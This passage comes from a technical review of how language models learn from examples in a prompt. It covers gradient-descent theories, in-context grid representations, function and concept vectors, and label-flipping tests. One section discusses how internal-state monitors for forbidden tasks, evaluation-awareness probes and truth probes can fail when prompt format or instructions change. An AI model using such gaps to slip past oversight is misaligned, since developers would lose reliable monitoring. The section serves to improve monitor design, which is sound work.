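Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two easily confused claims. The first is that some set of transformer weights carries out gradient descent on the prompt, and the second is that ordinary language training produces such weights. They give several reasons to doubt the second, though the regression results support the first.

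Researchers trained and tested the small transformers on sequences of (x, y) pairs from the same family of problems. A language model learns to predict ordinary text, and its in-context learning is a by-product. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the hand-built construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices to be zero, but the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. The construction also uses a scaling constant, η/N, that depends on the number of examples, while a language model has the same weights for two examples as for twenty. GPT-J's few-shot accuracy on a news classification task hardly changed over a stretch of training in which its weights kept changing, so its few-shot ability can't depend on one exact setting of the weights.

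The count of zeros is probably the weakest of these points. Von Oswald and colleagues note that only certain products of the matrices have to match their construction, and much denser matrices can have the same products.

The order of examples is a more serious difficulty. Gradient descent on the whole set averages the error over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. In-context learning is often very sensitive to order, which Shen and colleagues confirmed in LLaMA-7B by presenting the same eight demonstrations in ten different orders. This rules out an exact match with gradient descent on the whole set, but not with a procedure that fits the examples one at a time, because its result also depends on their order.

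Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the demonstrations and found that this changed its output probabilities differently than placing the demonstrations in the prompt did. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis for real language models. However, they fine-tuned all or selected parts of the model's weights, whereas the W in the regression work is a small formula that exists only in the internal states. A model could fit such a formula without behaving as if it had been fine-tuned.

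Later theory removes some of the simplifications. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that for a block made of attention followed by an MLP, adding context has exactly the same effect as changing the MLP's weights. The algebra is short. Let a be the attention output at the query without the context, a + δ the output with it, and M the first matrix of the MLP. Then

M(a + δ) = (M + (Mδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²) a

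The right side is the block without the context, with a rank-one update added to the matrix M. When the block has a residual connection, a vector must also change. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to the designs of Gemma, Llama, Falcon and Mistral models, and to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLPs for each token. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends it to any token and any block, but leaves to future work the study of the updates in models trained on language.

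These results address the complaint that the early theory covered only toy architectures. But they are weak evidence that models learn from examples, because the identity holds for any context, including a string of random words. The change to M also depends on a, so each query has its own change. To support the construction view, researchers would have to show that the changes move toward a fit as examples are added.

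### A hidden grid in the model's states

A more direct approach is to give a trained language model a structure that can't have been in its training data and look for that structure in its internal representations. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "math", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. They took a random walk on the grid, moving at each step to a horizontal or vertical neighbour, and listed the words along the way. Llama-3.1-8B was given only the list, and to continue it correctly, the model had to produce a neighbour of the last word.

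Park and colleagues averaged each word's states over the latest 50 tokens and plotted the averages with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. As the list grew from 200 to 1,400 tokens, the plot of layer 26 came to look like the grid. In a similar test with ten words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest. By layer 26 they were on opposite sides, as in the ring.

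To measure the effect without relying on pictures, they used Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the states of neighbouring words:

E = Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖², over all pairs (i, j) that are neighbours in the hidden graph

Low energy means that neighbours have similar states. Suppose three words form a line A–B–C and each state is a single number. With A = 0, B = 1 and C = 2, the energy is 1² + 1² = 2. With A = 0, B = 2 and C = 1, it is 2² + 1² = 5, because A and B are neighbours with distant states. The energy is also zero when all the words have the same state, even though such states would be useless. One remedy is to divide the energy by the same sum taken over all pairs, not just neighbours. That sum is 6 in both cases, so the scores are 0.33 and 0.83. Park and colleagues instead standardised the states and got similar but noisier results.

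The energy fell as the model read more of the walk, and it reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb quickly. The model could have scored well by remembering which words had appeared next to each other. To test this, Park and colleagues calculated how fast accuracy would rise if the model needed to see each word only once or twice. With 25 words, a model that needed to see each word once would reach about 98% accuracy after 100 tokens. Llama's accuracy matched neither prediction. It rose slowly at first and then faster, and the turning point came later for larger grids.

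Park and colleagues hypothesise that the model implicitly minimises this energy as it reads. They prove that if a set of states has the lowest possible energy without collapsing to a point, its two main components form a standard flat drawing of the graph. The pictures and the falling energy are therefore closely related evidence.

A simpler process might produce at least part of both. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, and the first head in the induction mechanism copies information from it. Averaging a word's states over many visits would mix in information about its neighbours and make the averages for neighbouring words more similar. This could happen even if the model never uses the grid as a map. Park and colleagues did find that changing the states along the main components affected the model's accuracy, but they describe this causal test as preliminary.

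They also tested words that already have a strong order, by shuffling the days of the week around a ring of seven. The two main components still showed the ordinary circle from Monday to Sunday, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context the model followed the new order anyway. The prompt had added a structure without erasing the old one. (Some researchers report a more drastic change in conversations, where the states that represent a statement as true can flip.)

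### Maps that models could not use

A model that has built a map should be able to use it for tasks other than continuing the walk. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, using three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B, an open model from another developer. They used grids and lines of 16 or 25 words, and found maps like those Park and colleagues found.

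The first test changed only the format of the prompt. In one version, the walk was at the start of the model's own reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to name a valid next word in its reply, a few formatting tokens later. The models did well in the first version and poorly in the second, although the maps were about equally good in both. A longer walk did not help.

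The second test gave the model a new task. After the walk, the prompt listed pairs of words that followed an unstated rule, such as "go two cells down", and then a new word to which the model had to apply the rule. Because the words were assigned to cells at random, the model could learn which word was two cells below another only from the walk.

The open models reached about 40% on the 4-by-4 grid, which is close to what guessing would achieve. Only eight pairs on that grid fit the two-cell rule, and the prompt showed six of them. Those six pairs and the query use 13 of the 16 words, so a model that guessed among the other three would be right a third of the time. For the one-cell rule, guessing any word that appeared next to the query in the walk would also give 33%.

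When Lepori and colleagues wrote out each word's coordinates in the prompt, accuracy was much higher, and some models passed 75% on the small grid, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. They also found that the states of the same words represented the grid clearly in the walk but more weakly in the example pairs, where the model needed it to work out the rule. They describe the representations as "largely inert", meaning that a researcher can decode them but they have little effect on the answer.

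They then tried four models from 2025 that write out their reasoning: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy was far lower on grids. Both Gemini models were nearly perfect when given the coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, the models usually mentioned a grid of the right size, which was enough to pass the lenient grading. Telling them the size of the grid improved their accuracy but didn't make it perfect. So they could often recognise the general shape but had trouble placing the words on it or using the result.

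### Solved examples from other worlds

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found that adding solved problems helps when they come from different "worlds". In their version, each world assigns fruit names to the cells of a grid. Each solved problem consists of a walk of 48 to 80 fruits, some pairs that illustrate moving two cells to the right, and a query with its answer. The model then gets a problem from a new world. Because the fruits sit in different cells each time, the model can't copy an answer from an earlier world. Lepori and colleagues had tried adding three solved problems without success, but theirs all used the same assignment of words.

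Accuracy rose in nine models as the number of demonstrations increased from 0 to 32. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% with 32 demonstrations and no written reasoning. Demonstrations helped even when they came from a graph of a different shape, such as a triangular grid or one whose edges wrap around.

The measurements contradict the explanation that the demonstrations gave the model a better map. Matsutani and colleagues trained a probe that turns each fruit's state into coordinates and predicts which fruits are neighbours. They scored it by how often it ranks a true pair of neighbours above a pair of non-neighbours, so chance is 0.5. At layer 20 of Qwen3-4B, the score was 0.78 without demonstrations and 0.76 with 16. The Dirichlet energy in the walk also stayed about the same.

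The subspace that held the map changed as demonstrations were added. On the 0-to-1 overlap measure, the subspaces with 0 and 16 demonstrations scored 0.75 at layer 4 but only 0.19 at layer 36. The subspaces with 16 and 32 demonstrations scored 0.88 at layer 36, so the subspace changed little after 16. Even at layer 36, the subspace changed only partly between 0 and 16 demonstrations. The overlap of 0.19 was still far above the 0.0008 or so expected for two random planes in this model, and a probe trained without demonstrations scored 0.66 on states with 16 of them, compared with 0.74 for a probe trained on those states.

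Matsutani and colleagues then tested whether the model used the map. They repeatedly found the subspace that held the map and removed the map's information from the walk. As a control, they removed an equal amount of information from random directions. The table shows how much each removal lowered the log-probability of the right answer on the 4-by-4 grid. A drop of 0.1 means the answer became about 10% less likely.

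| Model | No demonstrations: map removed | No demonstrations: random removal | 16 demonstrations: map removed | 16 demonstrations: random removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.117 | 0.221 | 0.106 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.023 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.039 |

The evidence that demonstrations make the model use its map more comes from removing the map. In Qwen3-4B, this did less damage than random removal when there were no demonstrations, and twice as much when there were 16. Across three models and five kinds of grid, the damage from removing the map increased relative to random removal in all 15 comparisons, and the increase was statistically significant in 12.

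The effect is less impressive in absolute terms, since removing the map lowered the log-probability more with 16 demonstrations than with none in only 8 of the 15 comparisons. In the first row of the table, the damage from removing the map barely changed, and most of the difference came from the control. A model with demonstrations may simply be less sensitive to random changes. The comparison with the control is still the fairer test, since any damage to the states can lower performance. But the result depends on the choice of control, and random directions don't show the effect of removing other information relevant to the task. The removal was also incomplete, as the probe's score at layer 20 of Qwen3-4B fell from 0.76 to 0.68, still well above chance.

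Two other measurements fit the idea of greater use. With demonstrations, a larger share of the last token's attention went to the walk and a smaller share to the example pairs, mainly in the middle and later layers. The words in those pairs, where Lepori and colleagues had found the map to be weak, also lined up better with the grid.

The demonstrations also teach the model to rule out words that the example pairs have already used, a shortcut that doesn't require a map. Matsutani and colleagues attribute a large part of the improvement to it. To check, they shuffled the order of the walk in the final problem, which destroys the information about neighbours. The Qwen3 models did nearly as well with the shuffled walk. GPT-6.1-Terra and two other closed models did clearly worse, so they were using the order of the walk. The clearest behavioural evidence for using a map therefore comes from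 closed models, whose internal states outside researchers can't examine. Most of the detailed internal evidence comes from models that gained little from using a map.

Matsutani and colleagues also report that solved examples from other worlds improved results on visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmarks, web navigation and the board game Othello. They did not look for maps in the internal states on these tasks, so the gains could have a different cause.

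### Subspaces that settle as examples accumulate

The hidden grids are artificial, and other researchers have looked for structure that forms during more ordinary tasks. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reverse dictionary task, in which the model reads a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and has to produce "moon". Llama-3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 75% with one demonstration to 88% with 24, and further demonstrations added little.

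Xu and colleagues tracked the last token's state across the layers. The main directions of variation changed quickly from layer to layer until about layer 40, after which the states stayed mostly within a shared subspace. They extracted this subspace from prompts with different sets of demonstrations and compared the results. As the number of demonstrations rose from 1 to 24, the subspaces and the arrangement of concepts inside them became steadily more alike. Beyond 24, both similarities levelled off, much as accuracy did.

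They tested whether the model depends on the subspace by moving only that part of a state from an intact prompt into a damaged one. In other runs, they deleted that part or deleted everything else. They conclude that the subspace is central to the model's predictions, and that attention heads in the early and middle layers build it for later layers to use.

The settling fits both the view that the model constructs a representation and refines it with each example and the selection view, because more examples also make the model more certain of the task. The model learned the word "moon" and its meaning in training, so this experiment can't show that the content is new in the way that a random grid of words is.

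Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, connect such subspaces to the regression theory. They assume that the tasks a prompt might demonstrate differ along only a few directions. In symbols, the rule is y = w · x with

w = Uβ

where w has d entries, β has a much smaller number r, and U is a fixed matrix that turns one into the other. Only β has to come from the examples. Under their assumptions, the main error in estimating it depends on r instead of d, which would help to explain why a few examples are enough for a model whose states have thousands of dimensions.

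The theory suggests that most of what the examples contribute should lie in a small subspace. To test this in Llama-3-8B, Tang and colleagues damaged prompts that demonstrated factual relations, then restored part of the model's state from the intact prompt. Restoring 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while restoring the rest recovered none. Restoring random subspaces of the same size had little effect, and inserting the subspace's contents from a different relation shifted the answers toward that relation. Tang and colleagues stress that a small subspace can carry the task information even if the full mechanism is much larger.

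These relations were also in the training data, so the experiment is compatible with selection. In fact, the mathematics in Tang and colleagues shows that the two views can describe the same calculation. Return to the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and suppose a model treats every slope β as a possible task, with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1, and expects noise of variance σ² in the answers. Bayes' rule gives the average slope

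β = Σ x_i y_i / (Σ x_i² + σ²) = 10 / (5 + σ²)

This is also the formula for ridge regression, a standard method of fitting a line while pulling its slope toward zero. Without noise, it gives a slope of 2, the same as the gradient step. With σ² = 1, it gives 1.67, so the prediction for x = 3 is 5. These numbers are the same whether we say the model selected a slope from a range it already knew or fitted a new one. The two views make different predictions only when a prompt demonstrates a task outside the range in training, or when its examples contradict what the model already knows. Experiments create such cases by randomising the labels or by training small transformers that can either select or fit.

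## The view that there is no single task representation

A capable model answers "Cairo" to both "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:" and "Name the capital of Egypt", though the prompts share only the word "Egypt". The third view of in-context learning holds that each prompt activates several partial mechanisms rather than a single internal representation of the capital-city task. These mechanisms overlap with those activated by other prompts but also depend on the prompt's form.

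Any one of these mechanisms could work by selection or by construction. The view is only that no single state at one position represents the task across all the ways a prompt can present it. Researchers have tested this by looking for such a state at different positions and by comparing prompts that ask for the same task in different ways.

### Decodable and transferable states

A task state is decodable if a classifier can identify from it which task the prompt demonstrates. It is transferable if it works as a task vector in a prompt without demonstrations. Li and colleagues measured both properties at the same positions in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights. Each example in their prompts had the form "Q: true", then "A: false" on the next line, so every example contained the same five format tokens: "Q", its colon, the line break, "A", and the colon just before the answer.

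Once the prompt contained one full example, linear classifiers could tell 14 tasks apart almost perfectly from the state at any of these tokens. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. The tasks use different words, which could make them easy to tell apart, but accuracy stayed high on a subset of tasks that share a vocabulary.

The state at the last colon worked as a task vector, but states from the other format tokens had almost no effect on most tasks when inserted at the matching tokens of a query without examples. So the model's states indicate the task throughout the prompt, but a state that can make the model do the task usually forms only right before an answer.

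The states at the last colon and at the other tokens have some information in common. When Li and colleagues inserted a state from the colon after "Q" at the last colon, it partly restored the task. Classifiers trained on the other tokens also worked at the last colon.

Adding examples did little to improve the task vector in the two counting tasks, which required the model to count the colours or fruits in a short list. Even with 32 examples, the vector recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples gave, in all three models. The models improved substantially with more examples, so they were learning the task from the prompt, but the state at the last colon did not contain enough information to transfer it. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which may be spread over several tokens or layers.

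A single vector also failed to carry a whole chain of tasks. When a prompt demonstrated several different tasks in sequence, such as an antonym followed by a translation, the vector from the last colon made the model do only the first task. States for the later tasks formed at the commas between the answers, but inserting those states alone did not fully restore the later tasks. An antonym task on its own had a different vector from the same task at the start of a chain, even though both vectors led to the same answers.

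Each of these tests inserts one state at one layer, so a failure shows that this state is insufficient but not where the rest of the information is. That information may be spread across the prompt, as Xiong and colleagues' task operators suggest for harder tasks.

### Function vectors from instructions

Davidson and colleagues asked whether an instruction and a set of demonstrations lead to the same function vector. The usual search for important attention heads uses prompts with shuffled answers. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues made uninformative prompts by replacing the instruction with a string of tokens about as probable as the original, a passage from Wikipedia, or an instruction for a different task. They averaged each head's effect over the three versions and kept the top 20 heads, as they did for demonstrations.

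In the best models, adding one of the resulting vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50%. Instructions and demonstrations shared 7 of their top 20 heads in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 of 20 in Llama-3.1-8B. Two random sets of 20 heads would share fewer than one on average in either model, so chance doesn't explain the overlap, but most heads in each set are specific to one kind of prompt.

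Adding both vectors at once usually gave higher accuracy than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But in a control experiment, adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both in some models, so part of the benefit comes from a stronger intervention.

The two sets of heads are also not interchangeable. Davidson and colleagues built hybrid vectors from the heads found with one kind of prompt and the outputs those heads produce on the other kind. Accuracy fell with both combinations, though usually less when instruction heads were paired with demonstration outputs. The instruction heads seem to play a minor part in processing demonstrations, while the heads that matter most for demonstrations contribute less to processing instructions. Individual instruction heads also had smaller effects than individual demonstration heads, so instruction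 processing is probably spread over more of the network.

Training history may explain some of this. Function vectors from demonstrations work in base models, which have learned only to predict text, but vectors from instructions work much better after post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. In OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training, the instruction vectors improved after training on example responses and again after training on preferences between responses. The final stage, reinforcement learning, added little.

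Three base models also did much better when Davidson and colleagues gave each one an instruction vector from its post-trained version. The base models could evidently do the tasks, so post-training may mainly have added a way to get from the wording of an instruction to a state that starts the task.

Ranking heads by their effects one at a time could miss combinations that work together. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) instead attached a gate with a value between 0 and 1 to every head in Llama 3 models, and adjusted all the gates together to improve the model's predictions on a task. Using a version of the method that contrasts two kinds of prompt, they could suppress the heads for instructions without disrupting learning from demonstrations, or the reverse. This is stronger evidence for separate mechanisms than a comparison of two top-20 lists.

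Nam and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with such lists. They fitted the gates ten times for each task from different random starting points. On syntax and commonsense questions, fewer than 5% of heads in most models helped in all ten fits, although more than half helped in at least one. A model can apparently do the same task with several different sets of heads, so two searches may return different sets even when the task and the prompts are the same.

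### The same examples in another format

Two prompts that both demonstrate the same task can still produce different representations of it if their formats differ. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) gave Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters examples of seven relations, including antonyms and plurals, in English, in another language, and as multiple-choice questions. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended examples and the other from multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, the vectors grouped by format instead of by relation, and those from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90.

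Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads that do represent the relation in a stable way. For each head, they calculated how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts. They ranked heads by how well these similarities matched a table with a 1 for pairs that demonstrate the same relation and a 0 for the rest. Adding up the outputs of the top heads gives a "concept vector". The top 20 concept-vector heads and the top 20 function-vector heads had only between 0 and 4 heads in common, depending on the model.

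Opiełka and colleagues showed how the two vectors differ using a prompt that contained antonym examples, then English-to-French translations, then the word "salty". Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The researchers then added an antonym vector and recorded which token gained the most probability.

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
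| --- | --- | --- |
| English examples | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French examples | "su", as in "sucré", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple-choice questions | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector from French examples pushed the model toward a French antonym, and the one from multiple-choice questions pushed it toward the opening bracket of an answer such as "(d)". Each seems to represent something like "give the antonym in this format". The concept vector produced the English antonym in all three cases.

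The concept vectors had little effect on bare queries, although they look like the common representation that the third view denies. They could strengthen a relation that the prompt already demonstrated, but they could not start the task by themselves. The patching search also did not select the concept vectors' heads, even when Opiełka and colleagues moved outputs between formats. So these models do have a format-independent representation of the relation, but it isn't the main cause of the answer. It could be an early step that detects the relation, or a backup that normally does little. Opiełka and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

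### Separating the categories and naming them

Function vectors reveal little about how a prompt changes the model's internal states for the text it has to process. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) studied this effect using sentences that express joy, sadness, fear, anger or surprise. They gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B either an instruction listing the five labels or up to 40 labelled examples. The states of sentences with the same label form a cloud of points, and they examined how easily a simple classifier could separate these clouds.

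Their measure is manifold capacity. It comes from shrinking the states to fewer and fewer dimensions:

1. Project all the states onto D random directions, so that each state becomes a list of D numbers.
2. Choose one label at random, and check whether a flat boundary can separate its cloud from the other four.
3. Repeat this many times for different values of D, and find the critical value D* at which the success rate rises most steeply.

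With P labels, the capacity is

α = P / D*

For instance, if the five clouds become separable at about 20 dimensions, the capacity is 5/20 = 0.25. If a different prompt makes them separable at 10, the capacity is 0.5. Higher capacity means a classifier needs fewer dimensions to tell the labels apart.

When Kirsanov and colleagues averaged the states over the words of each sentence, demonstrations raised the capacity considerably in the early and middle layers, where the instruction had little effect. The increase was about the same when the labels were letters or were consistently swapped so that "Joy" meant anger, so it must come mostly from seeing similar sentences. Demonstrations of a different task, such as naming a sentence's topic, also made the emotions easier to separate in these layers, though by less.

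At the last token, where the model produces its answer, the instruction and the demonstrations both raised the capacity, but demonstrations raised it more, even when there were only a few. Yet the model was less accurate with five or fewer demonstrations than with the instruction. Kirsanov and colleagues explain this by readout alignment, which is how well the arrangement of the states fits the unembedding matrix that turns them into words.

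An invented example shows how states can be easy to separate and still give wrong answers. Suppose each final state consists of two numbers, the logit of "Joy" followed by the logit of "Fear". Joyful sentences give the state (5, 1) and fearful ones give (5, 3). A classifier could separate them perfectly using the second number, but the model would answer "Joy" every time because 5 is larger than both 1 and 3. Adding the fixed vector (−3, 0) to both states changes them to (2, 1) and (2, 3). The two states are as far apart as before, but the model now answers correctly for both kinds of sentence.

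The choice of examples seems to affect this second step most. With five demonstrations, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on the examples, while the capacity at the last token barely changed. Even the worst runs had higher capacity than the instruction produced. Giving the same label every time would score 20%, so in the worst runs the model was probably often producing words that weren't labels. The instruction names all five labels, but a prompt with fewer than five demonstrations leaves some out, which alone could account for much of the instruction's advantage.

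Kirsanov and colleagues repeated the main experiments with Gemma 2 2B and two public datasets. They also trained "soft prompts", sequences of vectors placed before the text. The model was more accurate with soft prompts than with demonstrations, but soft prompts changed its internal states mainly in the later layers. They are therefore a third way to produce similar behaviour.

But both models were base models, and Davidson and colleagues found that post-training changes a lot about how models process instructions. An instruction might have a larger effect on the middle layers of a chat model. Like a probe, capacity may also reflect information that a classifier could read but the model does not use.

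Matsutani and colleagues found another sign that demonstrations change more than the final state. The average shift that solved examples cause in the representations of words in a random walk was nearly perpendicular to the task vector from just before the answer. Two random directions would also be nearly perpendicular, so this is weak evidence by itself, but it shows that the task vector doesn't capture that shift.

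### Two vectors in place of demonstrations

If choosing an answer and producing it are partly separate, it should be possible to improve one without the other. Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, did this without changing the model's weights. They trained two vectors for each task and added them to the token vectors at the start of the network. The "readout vector" is added to the last token and the words that introduce the answer, and the "context vector" is added to the rest of the query, including any image.

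Ding and colleagues tested the vectors separately in Idefics2, an open model that answers questions about images. With no vector, the model often ranked the right answer first among the task's possible answers but almost never produced it, because some other token ranked higher. Adding only the context vector raised the share of prompts where the right answer ranked first among the possible answers by 10 and 14 percentage points on two sets of questions, but the model still produced the right answer for only 0.3% and 10.5% of prompts. Adding only the readout vector made the model answer, and adding both vectors gave the best results on both measures.

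The context vector also made the answers depend more on the image. When the right answer was "no", the model with only the readout vector said "yes" 45% of the time. Adding the context vector reduced this to 26%, while the model still said "yes" about 80% of the time when that was the right answer. Most of the readout vector's change to the final state was the same for every prompt, like the fixed shift in the invented example. From the middle layers on, the context vector's change differed between prompts.

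The method also worked on text. On the 18 tasks of Hendel and colleagues, five language models averaged 12.5% with the query alone, 90.8% with fifteen demonstrations and 91.5% with the two vectors. Task vectors averaged 75.8%. A single trained vector shared by all the tokens scored roughly 28 to 44 points lower than two vectors, depending on the task.

The experiment by Ding and colleagues shows that a model can represent the right answer without giving it, and that one change can fix the choice while another fixes the output. It doesn't show that demonstrations work through the same two parts, because they trained the vectors on correct answers and decided in advance which tokens each one would act on. Their detailed tests of what each vector does also used image questions. They conclude that the vectors mainly bring out answers the model already has, which is close to the selection view.

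### The case for a shared representation

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the main reply to this view in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. They agree that function vectors depend on the form of the prompt, but argue that different prompts also activate a common mechanism, which other methods had missed. They decoded the output of each attention head with the logit lens and looked for heads whose top tokens describe the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the output of one head decodes to "cities" both for "The capital city of Japan is" and for a list of countries and capitals. For prompts about which company makes a product, the same head's output decodes to "companies".

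Yang and colleagues found that instructions and demonstrations for the same task shared 73% of their "lexical task heads" on average, whereas Davidson and colleagues had found an overlap of only 20% in the same model. The two results are compatible because the papers selected heads differently. Davidson and colleagues kept the heads with the largest effect on the answer, while Yang and colleagues kept those that produce a word for the task. The second rule is quite loose, since a head qualifies if one of its ten top tokens is a suitable word on at least 10% of the prompts. But unrelated tasks often used different heads, so the loose rule is unlikely to explain the whole overlap.

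Yang and colleagues also tested whether the heads affect the answer. They averaged the heads' outputs over prompts of one kind, multiplied the average by a constant, and patched the result into bare queries such as "Japan:". Averages from instructions and from demonstrations raised accuracy by similar amounts, but averages from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not. The heads seem to help other heads, which retrieve facts about the subject, pick out the right fact.

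The strength of this signal could also explain why accuracy depends so much on wording. Accuracy on antonyms differed by a factor of four between differently worded prompts for the same task. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical task heads, and did so more strongly. Adding demonstrations increased this activity, and for 14 of 17 tasks the activity rose along with accuracy. Boosting the heads fixed some of the prompts that had failed.

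Some failures came from competition between tasks. For the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the intended answer was the car's maker, Dodge, but the model answered "America". North Korea is both the producer of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country, so the second example fits both the "company" and "country" tasks. Such ambiguous prompts activated the heads for "company" less and the heads for "country" more. This result is consistent with the selection view, but it also means that a prompt can activate two tasks at once.

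The shared mechanism clearly contributes to performance, but how much varies widely by task. Across the 17 tasks, the heads recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, and Yang and colleagues call the mechanism partial. The patching also used outputs scaled above their average level, so it is better evidence of what the heads can do than of how much they contribute in an ordinary run. The method can find only representations that decode to words, so it suits tasks with a simple name.

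A model can therefore have a shared representation of a task and still rely on mechanisms that depend on the prompt. Researchers now mostly disagree about how much each contributes to the model's answer.

### Monitoring instructions and examples with one tool

Developers would like to monitor a model by reading its internal states, for example to detect that a prompt has given it a forbidden task. A prompt can specify the same task with an instruction in a system prompt or with a series of examples. A monitor built from the heads that matter for examples could miss the instruction, because most of the heads that matter for instructions are different. Davidson and colleagues draw this conclusion, but add that they can't prove that no common representation exists.

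Li and colleagues could read the task from almost any format token, so detecting a simple task may be fairly easy. Preventing the model from doing the task is harder, because the state that drives the answer forms again before each answer and sometimes at each part of a longer one. They advise against assuming that a model stays in one stable task state, and suggest that effective control may need to act at each of these points.

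A probe can also learn the format of its training prompts instead of the intended property. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined probes meant to detect whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use. A standard probe classified more than 94% of ordinary-use prompts written in a benchmark format as tests. Probes trained on data in which format and context varied independently learned to distinguish tests from ordinary use.

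Adding an instruction can also change how well an existing probe works. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a truth probe trained on arithmetic statements worked poorly on factual statements. When the prompt told the model to assess whether the statement was true, the same kind of probe ranked true factual statements above false ones 96% of the time. But with one wording of the instruction, a probe trained on another arithmetic task reached only 59% on the kind of statement it was trained on, where chance is 50%. A developer who tests a monitor without the product's system prompt may therefore misjudge its accuracy.

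*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared steering vectors built from seven types of prompt, including instructions, five demonstrations and combinations of the two. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. So a vector built from one type of prompt can be good for steering a behaviour but poor for detecting that behaviour when another type of prompt causes it.

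The lexical task heads are the most promising basis for a common monitor, because they produce similar outputs whether the prompt uses instructions or demonstrations. A safer design would train the monitor on both and test it on a form of prompt it has never seen. The experiments so far mostly use simple tasks with short answers, while a real system prompt may set dozens of rules and give the model a character to play. Davidson and colleagues expect difficulty with role prompts, explanations and deliberately disguised tasks, but they tested none of these.

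## Tests of whether examples select or teach

The simplest way to distinguish the selection and construction views is to give a model examples with wrong or meaningless labels. Suppose a model judges film reviews "positive" or "negative" with 90% accuracy after seeing correctly labeled examples. The table shows what the purest form of each view predicts when someone changes those labels.

| Labels in the examples | If the examples only select a known task | If the model only fits a rule to the pairs |
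| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | about 90% | about 50% |
| All flipped | about 90% | about 10% |
| Arbitrary words, such as "foo" and "bar" | about 50% | about 90% |

In the last row, an answer is correct if it is the word that the examples use for that kind of review. A model that recognises the task but ignores the pairs has no information about which word stands for "positive", so it should do no better than chance. The flipped labels are the least decisive test, because the model may have learned "give the wrong label" as a task in training, and flipped examples could then select it.

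### Random, flipped and arbitrary labels

Early results with random labels were close to the selection prediction. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion weights, each with two ways of scoring answers. Replacing the correct labels in 16 demonstrations with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points. Using random English words as labels lowered it by a further 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly, and replacing the example inputs with unrelated text usually lowered it by 3 to 16 points. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the format.

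One weakness of this evidence is that several of the models barely beat guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower their scores much. The results also varied more between tasks when every label was wrong. GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification but kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations on multiple-choice questions.

Larger models gave a different result with flipped labels. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023) flipped all the labels in prompts with 16 examples per class and scored the answers against the original labels. Averaged over six two-label tasks, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. That is about 84% of the drop expected if the model had followed the flipped rule as well as the ordinary one, which would have given 9.7%. The accuracy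 of small models mostly stayed at or above 50%.

Size was not the only factor, because the accuracy of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 fell only to about chance. Training on instructions also mattered. The accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31% with flipped labels, but their instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance. The instruction-tuned versions also did better than the originals when the labels were "foo" and "bar". Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning improves a model's use of new labels but strengthens its reliance on the ordinary meanings of familiar ones even more.

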